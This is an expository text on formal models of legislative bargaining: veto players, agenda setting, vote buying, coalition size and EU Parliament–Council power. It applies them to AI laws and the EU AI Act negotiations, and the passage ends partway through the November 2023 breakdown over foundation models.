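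Suppose the current law is at 2. A veto player at 5 accepts anything from 2 to 8, and a veto player at 4 accepts anything from 2 to 6, so together they can agree on a law between 2 and 6. A third veto player may have one of three effects:

- At 4.5, the new player accepts anything from 2 to 7, so the range stays at 2 to 6.
- At 3, the new player accepts nothing above 4, so the range shrinks to 2 to 4.
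- At 1, the new player accepts nothing stricter than 2, so the law can't change at all.

A new veto player can never widen the range of policies that can pass, and leaves it unchanged if the player's views lie between those of the others, as at 4.5. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". Counting institutions can therefore mislead. If American parties were fully united and one of them held the House, the Senate and the presidency, Tsebelis would count a single veto player. Because the parties are not fully united, he counts three and expects the distance between them to vary with election results.

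His European example is the Single European Act of 1987, which moved many Council decisions from unanimity to qualified majority. National governments lost their individual vetoes on those decisions, and the Council became one collective veto player. Hundreds of laws followed, and the EU completed its single market within five years. The timing fits the theory, although governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably also wanted the laws.

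For Tsebelis, whether stability is good or bad depends on what one thinks of the current law. The veto players who make a first frontier-AI law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. His theory gives only the range of laws that could pass, so predicting which one passes also requires knowing who proposes. In the example with players at 4 and 5, a proposer at 9 would get a law at 6, and a proposer at 3 would get one at 3.

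### Paying for a stricter rule

A proposer may be able to win over a reluctant pivot without weakening the text. Volden and Wiseman mention a common approach that adds side payments to a model with a policy scale. In the second case in the table, r is 4, the proposer is at 9, and the pivot at 5 accepts nothing above 6. Suppose the deal also includes a testing centre in the pivot's state that is worth 8 points to her, in the same units as her squared distance from the law. She loses 9 points from a law at 8, but the centre reduces her net loss to 1, the same as with no deal. The proposer can then get a law at 8 instead of 6.

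An exemption for an industry in her state could have the same effect, but if it covers many developers, the law is less strict in practice than its main provisions suggest.

In Volden and Wiseman's own model, one budget has to cover both a public good and private benefits, and there is no policy scale. The proposer's choice depends on how much members value a unit of their own private benefits relative to a unit of the public good. With five members, δ = 0.8 and a closed rule, their formulas give the following results.

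| Relative value of private benefits | Share spent on the public good |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% |
| Just above 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 62% |
| Above about 2.06 | 0% |

When the relative value of private benefits first passes 1, the proposer starts to take them and offers the others just enough of the public good to win their votes. As private benefits become more valuable, the others have more to gain from becoming the proposer, so they demand more of the public good to vote yes. Once the relative value passes 2.06, the proposer gives up less by winning two votes with private benefits, and so drops the public good from the bill.

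Amendments raise the public share in the middle range, because a member who gets the floor can replace the proposal. At a relative value of 2, an open rule raises that share from 62% to 89%. The model fits spending on safety testing better than it fits strict duties, because it assumes that every member wants more of the public good, and some legislators would prefer no duties at all.

The reversion point, at which nobody gets anything, matters less because members compare each offer with their continuation value, which is what they expect to get if bargaining continues. Volden and Wiseman note that various other unattractive reversion points would lead to the same result. The current law matters more when some members are content with it.

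### Estimating ideal points and the reversion point

The main weakness of these models is that analysts have to estimate both the ideal points and the reversion point. When a proposer who wants a strict law has to settle for the most that the pivot will accept, the law ends up at 2m − r, where m is the pivot's ideal point and r is the reversion point. Any error in the estimate of m is therefore doubled in the prediction. If r is 4, the model predicts a law at 5 when the pivot is at 4.5, and at 7 when the pivot is at 5.5.

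Votes narrow these estimates only a little. If a legislator votes for a law at 8 over a reversion point of 2, her ideal point is probably 5 or higher, but members at 5 and at 10 would cast the same vote. The reversion point can be just as uncertain. A formula fixed it in Oregon, but in Congress one member may compare a federal bill with existing state laws, while another compares it with the bill she expects the next Congress to pass.

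Proposers also face uncertainty about what will pass. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows exactly how everyone will vote, and they name uncertainty as a necessary extension. Suppose a proposer at 9 thinks the pivot is equally likely to be at 4.5 or 5.5, and the reversion point is 4. The proposer's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 9. A proposal of 5 would certainly pass, for a loss of 16. A proposal of 7 would mean a loss of 4 if it passed and 25 if it failed, or 14.5 on average. The proposer therefore does better on average by proposing 7, even though it has a 50% chance of failing.

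## How many votes will a proposer seek?

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that coalitions grow no larger than they must to win. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* reproduces two versions of his rule. The strict version covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, players can pay each other for support, and everyone is rational and fully informed. In such games, only minimal winning coalitions form, meaning those that would lose if any member left. In the looser version, meant for real politics, people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

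Suppose nine legislators vote by simple majority and each loser must pay 1 to the winning side. Five winners share 4, or 0.8 each. Seven winners share only 2, or 0.29 each, and nine winners would have nobody to collect from. Baron and Ferejohn's closed-rule game also produces a bare majority, because the proposer would have to give up δ/n for each additional vote without affecting whether the proposal passes.

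Bargaining over how strict a law should be works differently. Suppose the nine members have ideal points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and there is no law yet. Each member prefers a law to no law if its strictness is at most twice her ideal point. A law at 10 therefore gets five votes, a law at 6 gets seven, and a law at 2 gets all nine. A weaker law gets more votes whether or not the proposer wants them, so a unanimous vote for an AI law may just mean that its proposer chose a weak one.

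### Safety in numbers

Legislators often pass spending bills by huge margins. In 1998 a highway bill worth $217.9 billion over six years passed the House by 337 to 80 and the Senate by 96 to 4. Barry Weingast tried to explain such majorities in *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms* (1979). He compared a game in which bare majorities hand out local projects with one in which only a coalition of all legislators can do so. He showed that legislators expect to gain more from the second game before they know who will be in the majority.

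In an invented example, each of five districts wants a project that is worth 10 to it and costs 5, and all five share the costs equally. If a majority of three builds only its own projects, every district pays 3, so the three in the majority gain 7 each and the other two lose 3 each. A legislator with a three-in-five chance of being in the majority can expect to gain 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = 3. She does better if the legislature builds all five projects, because she then gains 5 for certain.

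The argument depends on each project being worth more than it costs. If the projects were worth only 4, including everybody would raise the expected loss from 0.6 to 1. Even when they are worth more than they cost, three members who already know that they are the majority can get 7 each by excluding the others. A norm of including everybody therefore needs something to sustain it, such as the prospect of being left out next time. A proposer could attract votes by sharing out regional AI testing centres, but could not share out an audit duty in this way.

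Uncertainty is a simpler reason to seek extra votes, and the looser version of Riker's rule allows for it. Suppose a bill needs five votes out of nine, and each member who has promised support has an independent 10% chance of voting no. With five promises, the bill has a 59% chance of passing. A sixth promise raises the chance to 89%, and a seventh to 97%.

A leader can also hold promised votes in reserve, so a bill that passes narrowly may have had more votes available. In a story about Sam Rayburn, Speaker of the US House in the 1950s, fourteen members who had pledged to support him if necessary sat in the front row during a close vote on an offshore oil bill. Rayburn won without needing at least one of them, and he let that member vote as his district wished.

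In the EU's Council, habits of consensus probably matter too. The same governments negotiate one law after another, so a government that is outvoted on one may be less helpful on later ones, much as laboratory subjects retaliated after offers they disliked. Governments also have to enforce much of EU law at home. A Council presidency therefore has reasons to keep negotiating after it has a qualified majority.

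### When an opponent can buy votes back

A large majority can also be the cheapest to buy, even for a proposer who knows how everyone will vote and doesn't value consensus. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder 1996) shows this with a model of two competing vote buyers. The first wants to pass a bill and makes offers to legislators. The second wants to keep the current law and can make final counteroffers after seeing the first buyer's offers. Payments could be money, an exemption, a local project or help with a later bill.

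Take nine legislators who don't care whether the bill passes, and an opponent willing to spend up to W to stop it. If the first buyer has a coalition of k members, the opponent must win back k − 4 of them to leave the bill with only four votes. The first buyer therefore has to make every group of k − 4 members cost at least W. Equal payments do this most cheaply, because the opponent would go after any members who had received less. Each member gets W/(k − 4), for a total of

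kW/(k − 4).

| Coalition size (k) | Members the opponent must win back | Payment to each member | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | W | 5W |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5W | 3W |
| 7 | 3 | 0.33W | 2.33W |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25W | 2W |
| 9 | 5 | 0.2W | 1.8W |

In a coalition of five, every member is critical, so the first buyer must pay each of them enough to match the opponent's whole budget, W. If he buys all nine members, the opponent must split that budget among five of them, and the first buyer can pay each member much less. He makes no offers if the bill is worth less than 1.8W to him. If it is worth more, he buys all nine votes and the opponent spends nothing. A lopsided vote with no visible resistance can therefore occur even when the opponent is well funded.

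These totals assume that a member who receives equal offers sides with the first buyer. If ties favoured the opponent, the first buyer would have to pay slightly more. The totals also assume that members are indifferent to the bill. If each member needs a further payment of c to overcome her dislike of it, every additional member adds c to the total. A coalition of six is then cheapest when c = W, and a bare majority is cheapest when c is above 2W. So the model predicts the largest majorities where opponents have a lot to spend and most legislators have no strong view, as may be true of a technical provision on testing AI models.

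Ending debate in the US Senate takes 60 votes. By the same arithmetic, a coalition of exactly 60 senators would cost 60W, while a coalition of all 100 would cost about 2.4W. Senators do have views on AI, so these figures only illustrate how vulnerable a coalition is when it has no votes to spare.

In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) used a counterexample to show that Groseclose and Snyder had misstated the condition under which a minimal majority forms. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the counterexample in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* and said that their result holds if the winning buyer leaves some coalition members unpaid. The nine-member calculation does not depend on the misstated condition.

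The order of moves is more controversial. Critics ask what would stop the opponent from approaching legislators at the same time as the first buyer. Groseclose and Snyder reply that a bill has to beat the current law, so those who want change must build a majority first, and opponents may get another chance in a later session. That is a fair description of Congress, where opponents can attack a bill at several stages. But supporters can also respond between those stages, so the opponent does not always move last.

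In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) tested both versions on students in Zurich. The students played the two buyers, and a computer cast each of the seven legislators' votes for whichever buyer gave that legislator more. A win was worth 300 to the first buyer. The table gives the results for five of the seven scenarios when the buyers moved in turn.

| Value of a win to the opponent | Each legislator's dislike of the bill | Predicted coalition | Average coalition when the first buyer won | First buyer's win rate |
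|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 5.8 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 5.1 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 6.2 | 49% |
| 180 | 19.5 | None | None | 0% |

The theory predicts that the first buyer will win every time in the first four scenarios, but the students in that role won much less often. In the fourth, about a third of them made no offers, although they could have won at a profit. They bought more than four votes when it paid to do so. But they also bought an average of 5.1 in the second scenario, where four would have been cheapest, so caution rather than the model's logic may explain some of the extra votes.

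When both buyers moved at once, winning coalitions in the first four scenarios still averaged between 4.9 and 5.8 members, so large majorities do not depend entirely on the opponent moving last. But the sequential model's predictions then explained only 10% of the variation in how many legislators the first buyer approached, compared with 42% when the buyers took turns.

### Recorded votes on AI laws

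Votes on AI laws are won by much more than a bare majority. The European Parliament's May 2023 press release *AI Act* gives the committee vote on the AI Act, IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* gives the vote on the negotiating position, and Kroet's *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2024) gives the final vote. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the figures for the Digital Omnibus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives those for the Senate. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the Omnibus but gives no tally.

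| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Council, position on the AI Act | Unanimous | – | – |
| May 2023 | Parliament committees, draft mandate on the AI Act | 84 | 7 | 12 |
| June 2023 | Parliament, negotiating position on the AI Act | 499 | 28 | 93 |
| February 2024 | Council, agreed text of the AI Act | Unanimous | – | – |
| March 2024 | Parliament, agreed text of the AI Act | 523 | 46 | 49 |
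| July 2025 | US Senate, removal of a moratorium on state AI laws | 99 | 1 | – |
| June 2026 | Parliament, Digital Omnibus on AI | 423 | 57 | 174 |
| June 2026 | Council, Digital Omnibus on AI | Adopted, no tally | – | – |

The table leaves out the final votes on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which would need the same caution.

Even the Omnibus, the least popular of these texts, received 182 more votes than it needed for a majority of those voting yes or no. Taken at face value, the figures count against the strict size principle. They do not show which alternative is right, because universalism, insurance against defections, competition with an opponent, and a text weak enough to please nearly everyone would all produce large majorities. Members of the European Parliament also tend to vote with their political groups, so a negotiator who needs ten more votes may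 have to win over a group that brings fifty.

A final vote is even harder to interpret because it comes after the concessions have been made. Agence Europe (2024) notes that the last trilogue on the AI Act took 37 hours, and its concessions were already in the text by the March 2024 vote. A yes vote showed only that a member preferred the whole package to reopening the talks or having no Act. Between June 2023 and March 2024, votes in favour rose by 24 and votes against by 18, while abstentions fell by 44. These totals do not show who changed their vote or which concession persuaded them.

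Once members know the result, they can also use their votes for other purposes. In June 1990 the US House voted on a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning, and 144 noes were enough to defeat it. Before the noes reached 144, only 28% of the Democrats who had voted supported the amendment. Afterwards, 73% of the remaining Democrats did, probably because the amendment was popular with their constituents and could no longer pass. In other cases members join the winners to share the credit or avoid an awkward voting record. For this reason, the Senate's 99–1 vote probably understates support for the moratorium, which would hardly have got into the budget bill with only one supporter.

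Bills that lack support usually don't reach a final vote. Suppose ten AI bills have support ranging from 30% to 75% of a chamber, in steps of five points, and its leaders schedule only those with at least 60%. The average bill has 52.5% support, but the four that get a vote average 67.5%, even though nobody sought extra votes. The House Science Committee's AI bills, for example, will be missing from any comparison of final votes until they reach the floor.

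Votes on individual amendments are better evidence if members cast them before the outcome is clear. If a legislator votes for a stricter audit rule and later for a bill without one, the two votes together reveal more about her preferences than the final vote alone. Committee votes can also help, but only if the committee is still bargaining. The 84–7–12 committee vote of May 2023 was about as lopsided as the full Parliament's vote a month later, which suggests that the political groups had already settled most of their differences.

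Leaked drafts and national position papers can show who asked for a concession and how many votes the proposer had when granting it. If a presidency stops making concessions once it has a qualified majority, that supports Riker. If it keeps making them, that fits Groseclose and Snyder's model, which also implies that it should concede most when opponents are trying hardest to win over its supporters. Governments may exaggerate in their position papers to gain leverage, so researchers would need successive drafts to see what each government eventually accepted.

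## Who gains more when the European Parliament and the Council negotiate?

The Parliament and the Council can each veto a law under codecision, the older name for the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. But in *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) calculate that the Council has about 15 times as much influence on the result. Their main reason is that the Council needs a larger majority to act, so the government that casts its deciding vote usually wants less change than the Parliament does. Other theorists expect a more equal bargain, and simple compromise models that ignore most of the procedure have predicted EU laws better than models that follow it closely.

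### How the Parliament got its veto

The debate began with the cooperation procedure, which came into force in 1987. König and Pöter (2001), in *Examining the EU Legislative Process*, describe how it worked. The Council first adopted a common position, normally by qualified majority. If the Parliament rejected that position, only a unanimous Council could pass the law. The Parliament could also propose amendments, and if the Commission endorsed them, the Council could accept them by qualified majority.

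Tsebelis argued in 1994 that the rule on amendments made the Parliament a "conditional agenda setter". Governments needed unanimity to change an amendment that the Commission supported, but only a qualified majority to accept it, so the Parliament could write a text that was easier to adopt than to alter. Steunenberg, Moser and Crombez (1996), in *Legislative Procedures in the European Community*, disagreed because they thought the Commission kept control of the text by foreseeing the Parliament's amendments when it drafted the proposal. They argued that the Parliament had only a conditional veto, which mattered when the Parliament wanted less change than the Commission and a qualified majority of governments, and when at least one government would refuse to override it.

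The two camps also differ over what governments compare a proposal with. In a hypothetical example, seven governments have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on the scale of strictness, and a qualified majority requires five votes. There is no law yet, so the reversion point is 0. The Commission and the Parliament both want 8. The government at 4 is the pivot, because exactly five governments want a law at least that strict.

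If the pivot compares the proposal with having no law, as Tsebelis's critics assume, it accepts anything up to 8. But the seven governments could unanimously agree on a law at 2, since even the government at 1 finds that no worse than having no law. If the pivot compares the proposal with the law at 2, as Tsebelis and Garrett (2000) assume in *Legislative Politics in the European Union*, it accepts nothing above 6. Their account therefore predicts a weaker law, even though it gives the Parliament more say over the text.

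König and Pöter tested both accounts on proposals that had gone through the cooperation procedure. They collected the positions that each government, the Commission and the Parliament had held beforehand, used them to derive each camp's prediction, and compared it with the law published in the EU's Official Journal. The Parliament had a chance to set the agenda on almost half of the issues, but could have used a veto on only a few. Both camps overestimated how far the Commission and the Parliament could push the Council. The two institutions nearly always held similar positions, so it was hard to tell which had caused a change.

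Codecision, which began in 1993, added a Conciliation Committee with equal numbers from the Council and the Parliament. Crombez (1999), in *Institutional Reform and Codecision in the European Union*, modelled the original version, in which the two institutions could still vote on the Commission's proposal if conciliation failed. The Commission therefore had to find a proposal that both preferred to no law and would not jointly replace. For the seven governments described above, with the Parliament at 8, any law from 4 to 8 meets both conditions. The Parliament and five governments would replace anything below 4 with a stricter law, and the pivot would prefer no law to anything above 8. Any change to a proposal within the range would lose the support of either the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so the Commission could choose the point it liked best.

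The Treaty of Amsterdam removed the fallback to the Commission's proposal in 1999. Since then, no new law passes if conciliation fails, so the Parliament has the same veto as the Council. Crombez finds that the range of possible laws on a single issue stayed the same, but whoever drafts the joint text now chooses within it. He concludes that the reform made the Commission formally irrelevant and could hurt the Parliament. For example, if the Commission wanted 8, the Parliament would have got its ideal law under the old rules, but under the new ones the law ends up at 5 if a government at 5 drafts the joint text.

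The reform that gave the Parliament an equal veto came partly from earlier bargaining. According to *Constitutional agenda-setting through discretion in rule interpretation*, the Parliament interpreted gaps in the earlier treaty to its own advantage and threatened not to cooperate unless governments accepted its reading. This gave governments a reason to accept the reform.

### What the Commission can still do

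Crombez's conclusion applies once the Commission has proposed a law. Its near-monopoly on proposing laws lets it decide whether negotiations start. If the Commission wanted a law at 1 and expected Parliament and the Council to agree on 4, it would do better to propose nothing, since that would leave the status quo at 0, which is closer to 1. Napel and Widgrén suggest that this kind of anticipation may explain why Parliament and the Council rarely end in open deadlock.

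If the Commission gives a negative opinion on the Parliament's amendments at second reading, the Council can accept them only unanimously. The Commission loses this power in conciliation, where a qualified majority is enough. Crombez adds that the Commission's expertise and the informal rules of EU lawmaking may weaken his result, and Tsebelis and Garrett similarly expect the Commission's influence to be more informal than formal.

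Tsebelis and Garrett expect the Commission to side with the Parliament over how much power should move to the EU, but more often with the Council in left–right disputes about regulation. A law on frontier AI can raise both issues because it may create an EU-level regulator and restrict what companies do. The Commission could then support the Parliament on enforcement but oppose it on how strict companies' duties should be.

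### Splitting the gains or splitting the distance

Models of the current procedure differ mainly in how they describe the final negotiation, and *Codecision in context* (2016) attributes their conflicting findings on the Parliament's power to this difference. If the Council's pivotal member prefers a policy at 4 on a scale, the Parliament prefers 8, and failure to agree leaves policy at 0, then a final take-it-or-leave-it offer produces a law at 4 when the Council makes it and at 8 when the Parliament does. Napel and Widgrén reject both models because neither institution could credibly refuse to keep negotiating after its offer failed.

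They instead assume that the institutions exchange offers for as long as they like and lose little from a few weeks' delay. Theorists usually approximate the result of such a negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. If losses equal the distance from an ideal point, the pivot loses 4 without a law and x − 4 with a law at x, for any x between 4 and 8. Its gain is therefore 8 − x. The Parliament's loss falls from 8 to 8 − x, a gain of x. The product is

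x(8 − x),

which is largest at x = 4. A law below 4 would be worse for both.

| Law | Council's gain | Parliament's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Napel and Widgrén prove that this result holds generally on a single scale. When both institutions want to move the law in the same direction and each one's loss equals the law's distance from its ideal point, the one nearer the reversion point gets its ideal law. The other's ideal point has no effect. If the Parliament's ideal point moved from 8 to 10, a law at x would still improve its position by x, and the bargain would stay at 4. The Parliament is in a weak position because it gains from every step away from 0, while the Council has everything it wants once the law reaches 4.

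A compromise that gives both institutions equal weight would instead put the law at 6. According to Koenig, Lindberg and colleagues (2007), Tsebelis and Garrett expect equally patient institutions to "split the difference". The dispute is partly about whether this means splitting the distance between the institutions' positions or splitting the gains from having a law. A law at 6 is halfway between their positions, but the Parliament gains three times as much as the Council compared with having no law. Their gains are equal if the law is at 4.

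The Parliament could reach 6 in the Nash bargain only if failure hurt the Council more in some other way. Suppose that a collapse of the talks also embarrasses both institutions. If they lose equally from the embarrassment, the law stays at 4. If the Council loses 4 points more from it than the Parliament does, the law rises to 6. A Council presidency that badly wants a deal before its six months run out may therefore concede more than we would expect from the positions alone.

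The extreme result also depends on how losses grow with distance. With squared losses, as in the committee of three, the product becomes x²(8 − x)(16 − x), and the law comes out at about 4.9, still on the Council's side of the midpoint. Napel and Widgrén show that this holds whenever both institutions have the same loss function and losses grow at least proportionally with distance. The Parliament's position now has a small effect, and moving it from 8 to 10 raises the law by about 0.1.

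### Why the Council's pivot is closer to the current law

The Council needs five votes from the seven governments, so the pivot for a stricter law is at 4. It would be at 5 if four votes were enough and at 1 under unanimity. With a higher threshold, the Council needs the support of governments that want less change, which weakens the law it would choose but strengthens its bargaining position against the Parliament.

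To measure how much this matters, Napel and Widgrén placed every member of the Parliament and every government at random on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same distribution for both institutions, so any difference in influence had to come from the rules. They also drew the reversion point at random. They asked how far the final law would move, on average, if an institution's ideal point shifted slightly. A value of 0.5 means the law moves half as far as the ideal point.

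| Assumptions | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 15 member states with equal votes | 0.557 | 0.061 |
| 25 member states with equal votes | 0.590 | 0.023 |
| 25 member states with their actual voting weights | 0.543 | 0.037 |
| The same, with the Parliament as seven equal party groups | 0.464 | 0.089 |
| The same, with the Parliament as a single party | 0.390 | 0.097 |

The figures measure influence, not satisfaction, and an institution can be satisfied with a law it did little to shape. The Council's advantage of about 15 to 1 also depends on the assumption that members of the Parliament act independently. They vote largely by party, and treating the parties as seven blocs cuts the advantage to about 5 to 1.

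A higher threshold does not always help the Council, because the two pivots may want to move the law in opposite directions, in which case nothing passes. Napel and Widgrén find that the Council's influence peaks when its threshold is about 65% of the votes. Under unanimity, the two institutions would find a change they both wanted in less than 8% of cases.

The Council has changed its voting rule since Napel and Widgrén wrote, when it needed about 72% of weighted votes, roughly equivalent to 18 of 25 governments. On a scale from 0 to 1 with the reversion point at 0, the old rule puts the Council's pivot at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.50 for the Parliament's. By the same calculation, today's requirement of 15 governments out of 27 would put the Council's pivot at 0.46. The population test lowers that figure, and if it in effect required 18 governments, the pivot would be at 0.36. So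 the Council's advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests, but it would not disappear.

The Parliament faces a higher threshold of its own at second reading, when it needs a majority of all its members, present or not, to amend or reject the Council's position. If 600 of the 720 members attend, the required 361 votes are about 60% of those present, so the Council's text can survive even if most of them oppose it. *Bicameral politics in the European Union* argues that this change in threshold gives the Council conditional agenda-setting power, an advantage Tsebelis had once attributed to the Parliament.

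### What trilogues add

The formal models end in the Conciliation Committee, but legislators now settle almost everything earlier. Trilogues began in 1994 as informal preparation for conciliation, according to *The Corridors of Power in Brussels* (Egendal, 2025), a dissertation based on interviews with negotiators and observation of their work. In the 2019–2024 term, Parliament and the Council adopted every agreed law at first reading or early in the second. Conciliation still matters to the theory because failed negotiations would end up there, so neither side should accept less in a trilogue than it expects to get in conciliation.

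Trilogues give the negotiators some freedom from the institutions that sent them, because the final votes are close to a closed rule and seldom reject the agreed text. Even in the 1999–2004 term, the Parliament rejected only two of 86 conciliation agreements. In the example with seven governments, the pivot at 4 would accept a law at 6 if the alternative were no law. A presidency that wants 6 could therefore negotiate as though 6 were the Council's position. Napel and Widgrén say in a footnote that a presidency can use its control of the agenda to pick a position it prefers, within limits. The limit here is 6, because five governments would want a weaker law than anything above 6.

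The Parliament would have had no influence on the law at 6, because the presidency would still be the side nearer the reversion point. Yet the law would look like an equal compromise between the Council's pivot and the Parliament, and a researcher who knew only the final text and the two institutions' positions could not tell whether the Parliament had influenced it.

The Parliament has a reason to exaggerate its position in a negotiating mandate only if it expects the Council to bargain by splitting the distance between the opening positions. If the Parliament is at 8 but sends negotiators who insist on 10, splitting the distance raises the law from 6 to 7, while the Nash bargain with linear losses stays at 4.

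These calculations assume that everyone knows everyone else's position. In practice, a presidency that has spent months talking to the governments knows more about the Council's pivot than the Parliament's negotiators do. If the presidency convinces the negotiators that the pivot is at 3 when it is at 4, they may settle for a law at 3. Informal contacts limit such bluffing. Egendal, who interned at Denmark's representation in Brussels, recalls that national officials were constantly in touch with other governments, the Commission and their own capitals to find out what was likely to happen. Egendal doubts that anyone takes official minutes of trilogues, so outsiders usually cannot tell who bluffed.

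### Trading one issue for another

The same negotiators usually handle every article of a bill, so they can trade concessions. Suppose a bill covers audits and fines, and the reversion point is 0 on both. The Council wants 4 on audits and 8 on fines, while the Parliament wants 8 on audits and 4 on fines. The Parliament cares three times as much about audits as about fines, and the Council cares three times as much about fines as about audits.

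If they bargain over each issue separately, the institution nearer 0 gets its way each time, and both issues end up at 4. Each institution then loses 12 points on the issue it cares about most and nothing on the other. If they trade, both issues can go to 8. Each institution then gets its ideal law on its priority and loses only 4 points on the other issue, so both are better off, and the law is twice as strict on both issues. A trade can thus move the law further from the reversion point, but only if the institutions have different priorities; if both cared equally about audits and fines, they would gain nothing from this exchange.

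Napel and Widgrén leave trades across issues between the Parliament and the Council out of their model because different parliamentary committees and ministers handle different laws. This reason applies less to trades within a single bill. Napel and Widgrén expect more trading inside the Council, where the same governments meet repeatedly. Crombez has also modelled trades across issues and concludes that the Commission makes them easier. If it does, the Commission has more influence than his single-issue model implies.

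### Why simple models predict better

The best-known test of these theories comes from a research project called Decision-making in the European Union. The project compared how well several models predicted the outcomes of the same disputes, and Thomson and colleagues published the main results in 2006. Simple compromise models did better than procedural ones. A typical compromise model averages the players' positions, giving more weight to players with more voting power. For the seven governments above, with equal weights, the average is about 4.9, whereas the pivot is at 4.

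Napel and Widgrén acknowledge that procedural models had done poorly in the project's early results. They describe an explanation by the political scientist Christopher Achen, who thinks legislators reach compromises informally and then use the official procedure to adopt them. This would explain why the Council so often decides unanimously when it needs only a qualified majority. But Napel and Widgrén point out that ministers on the losing side may pretend to agree to save face.

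They reply that they set out to find biases in the rules, not to predict particular laws. They also argue that the two approaches are compatible. Even if governments compromise among themselves, the Council will keep an advantage over the Parliament as long as the pivot has some extra influence on the compromise. The advantage would be smaller, because a position at 4.9 is further from the reversion point than one at 4.

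The observed positions give some support to the idea that the Parliament bargains from the weaker side. Koenig (2008) reports that in almost half of the proposals in the project's data, the Commission and the Parliament both wanted more integration than the governments. In such cases the Council is nearer the current law, so the Nash bargain favours it. Tsebelis and Garrett, however, expect a pro-integration Parliament to get laws that go further than the Council's pivot prefers. A fair test would need cases in which the two predictions differ by more than the likely error in the estimated positions.

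The results can also depend on how broadly researchers measure those positions. König and Pöter note that some studies place each player on a broad scale from less to more integration, while others treat every disputed provision separately. A government might support a stronger EU role in general but oppose a particular audit rule, so the same law could be evidence for one model on the broad scale and for its rival when each provision is measured separately.

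Procedural models are especially vulnerable to mistakes about the reversion point. Suppose the Nash model is exactly right, with the Council at 4 and the Parliament at 8. If the reversion point is 0, the law will be at 4. If it is 9, perhaps because strict duties will soon take effect automatically, the Parliament is nearer to it and the law will be at 8. A researcher who confuses the two cases will make a prediction that is off by 4. The equal-weight compromise predicts 6 in both cases, so it is off by 2.

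The true model would therefore have a smaller average error than the compromise only if the researcher identified the reversion point correctly more than half the time. If the test squared the errors, as many statistical tests do, the researcher would have to be right more than three-quarters of the time. Part of the compromise models' success may come from leaving out a quantity that is hard to measure. That makes them a good choice for predicting many laws at once, but researchers cannot use them to predict what would happen if a deadline or an existing law changed the reversion point.

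## What explains the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models?

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of legal duties on foundation models. A month later the EU's negotiators agreed on legal duties, the heaviest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In February 2024 all three governments voted for the result. The Council's voting rule explains much of this, because the three could not block the Act without a fourth government. It does less to explain why they objected so late, when the Council had been working on rules for general-purpose AI since 2021.

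### Opening positions

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how successive Council presidencies added them. Under Slovenia's text, the Act applied to a general-purpose system only if someone sold or used it for an application the Act covered. France's presidency then put duties on general-purpose systems that might serve as high-risk systems or parts of them, where high-risk systems are those used in fields such as hiring, education and policing. The Czech presidency proposed that such general-purpose systems meet every requirement for high-risk systems.

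In their joint position of December 2022, the governments agreed that some duties should exist but left the details for later. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Commission would first assess the likely impact and then issue an implementing act, a measure it adopts under the supervision of national officials, to specify how the high-risk rules applied.

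The Parliament's June 2023 mandate applied to the models themselves, before anyone built them into a product. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the mandate's definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many tasks. Providers would have had to account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The mandate was already a compromise. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and members on the right objected.

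These positions do not fit neatly on one scale of strictness, because a government could want strict duties on a hiring tool built on GPT-4 and none on GPT-4 itself.

### From agreement to breakdown

On 24 October 2023, the negotiators seemed to agree on tiered rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. The Parliament gave up its plan to impose the same duties on all foundation models. The day before, Tudorache had said in an interview for Fleming-Jones's *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* that he saw no scenario in which the rules on these models would disappear, and that any definition would cover ChatGPT.

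Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November that would require all providers to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The main open question was who would define "most powerful". The Council side wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act.

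On 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), France, Germany and other governments rejected the tiered approach, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP that he would have given the Act a 10% chance at best that day, but that he was back to 50% by the following Wednesday.

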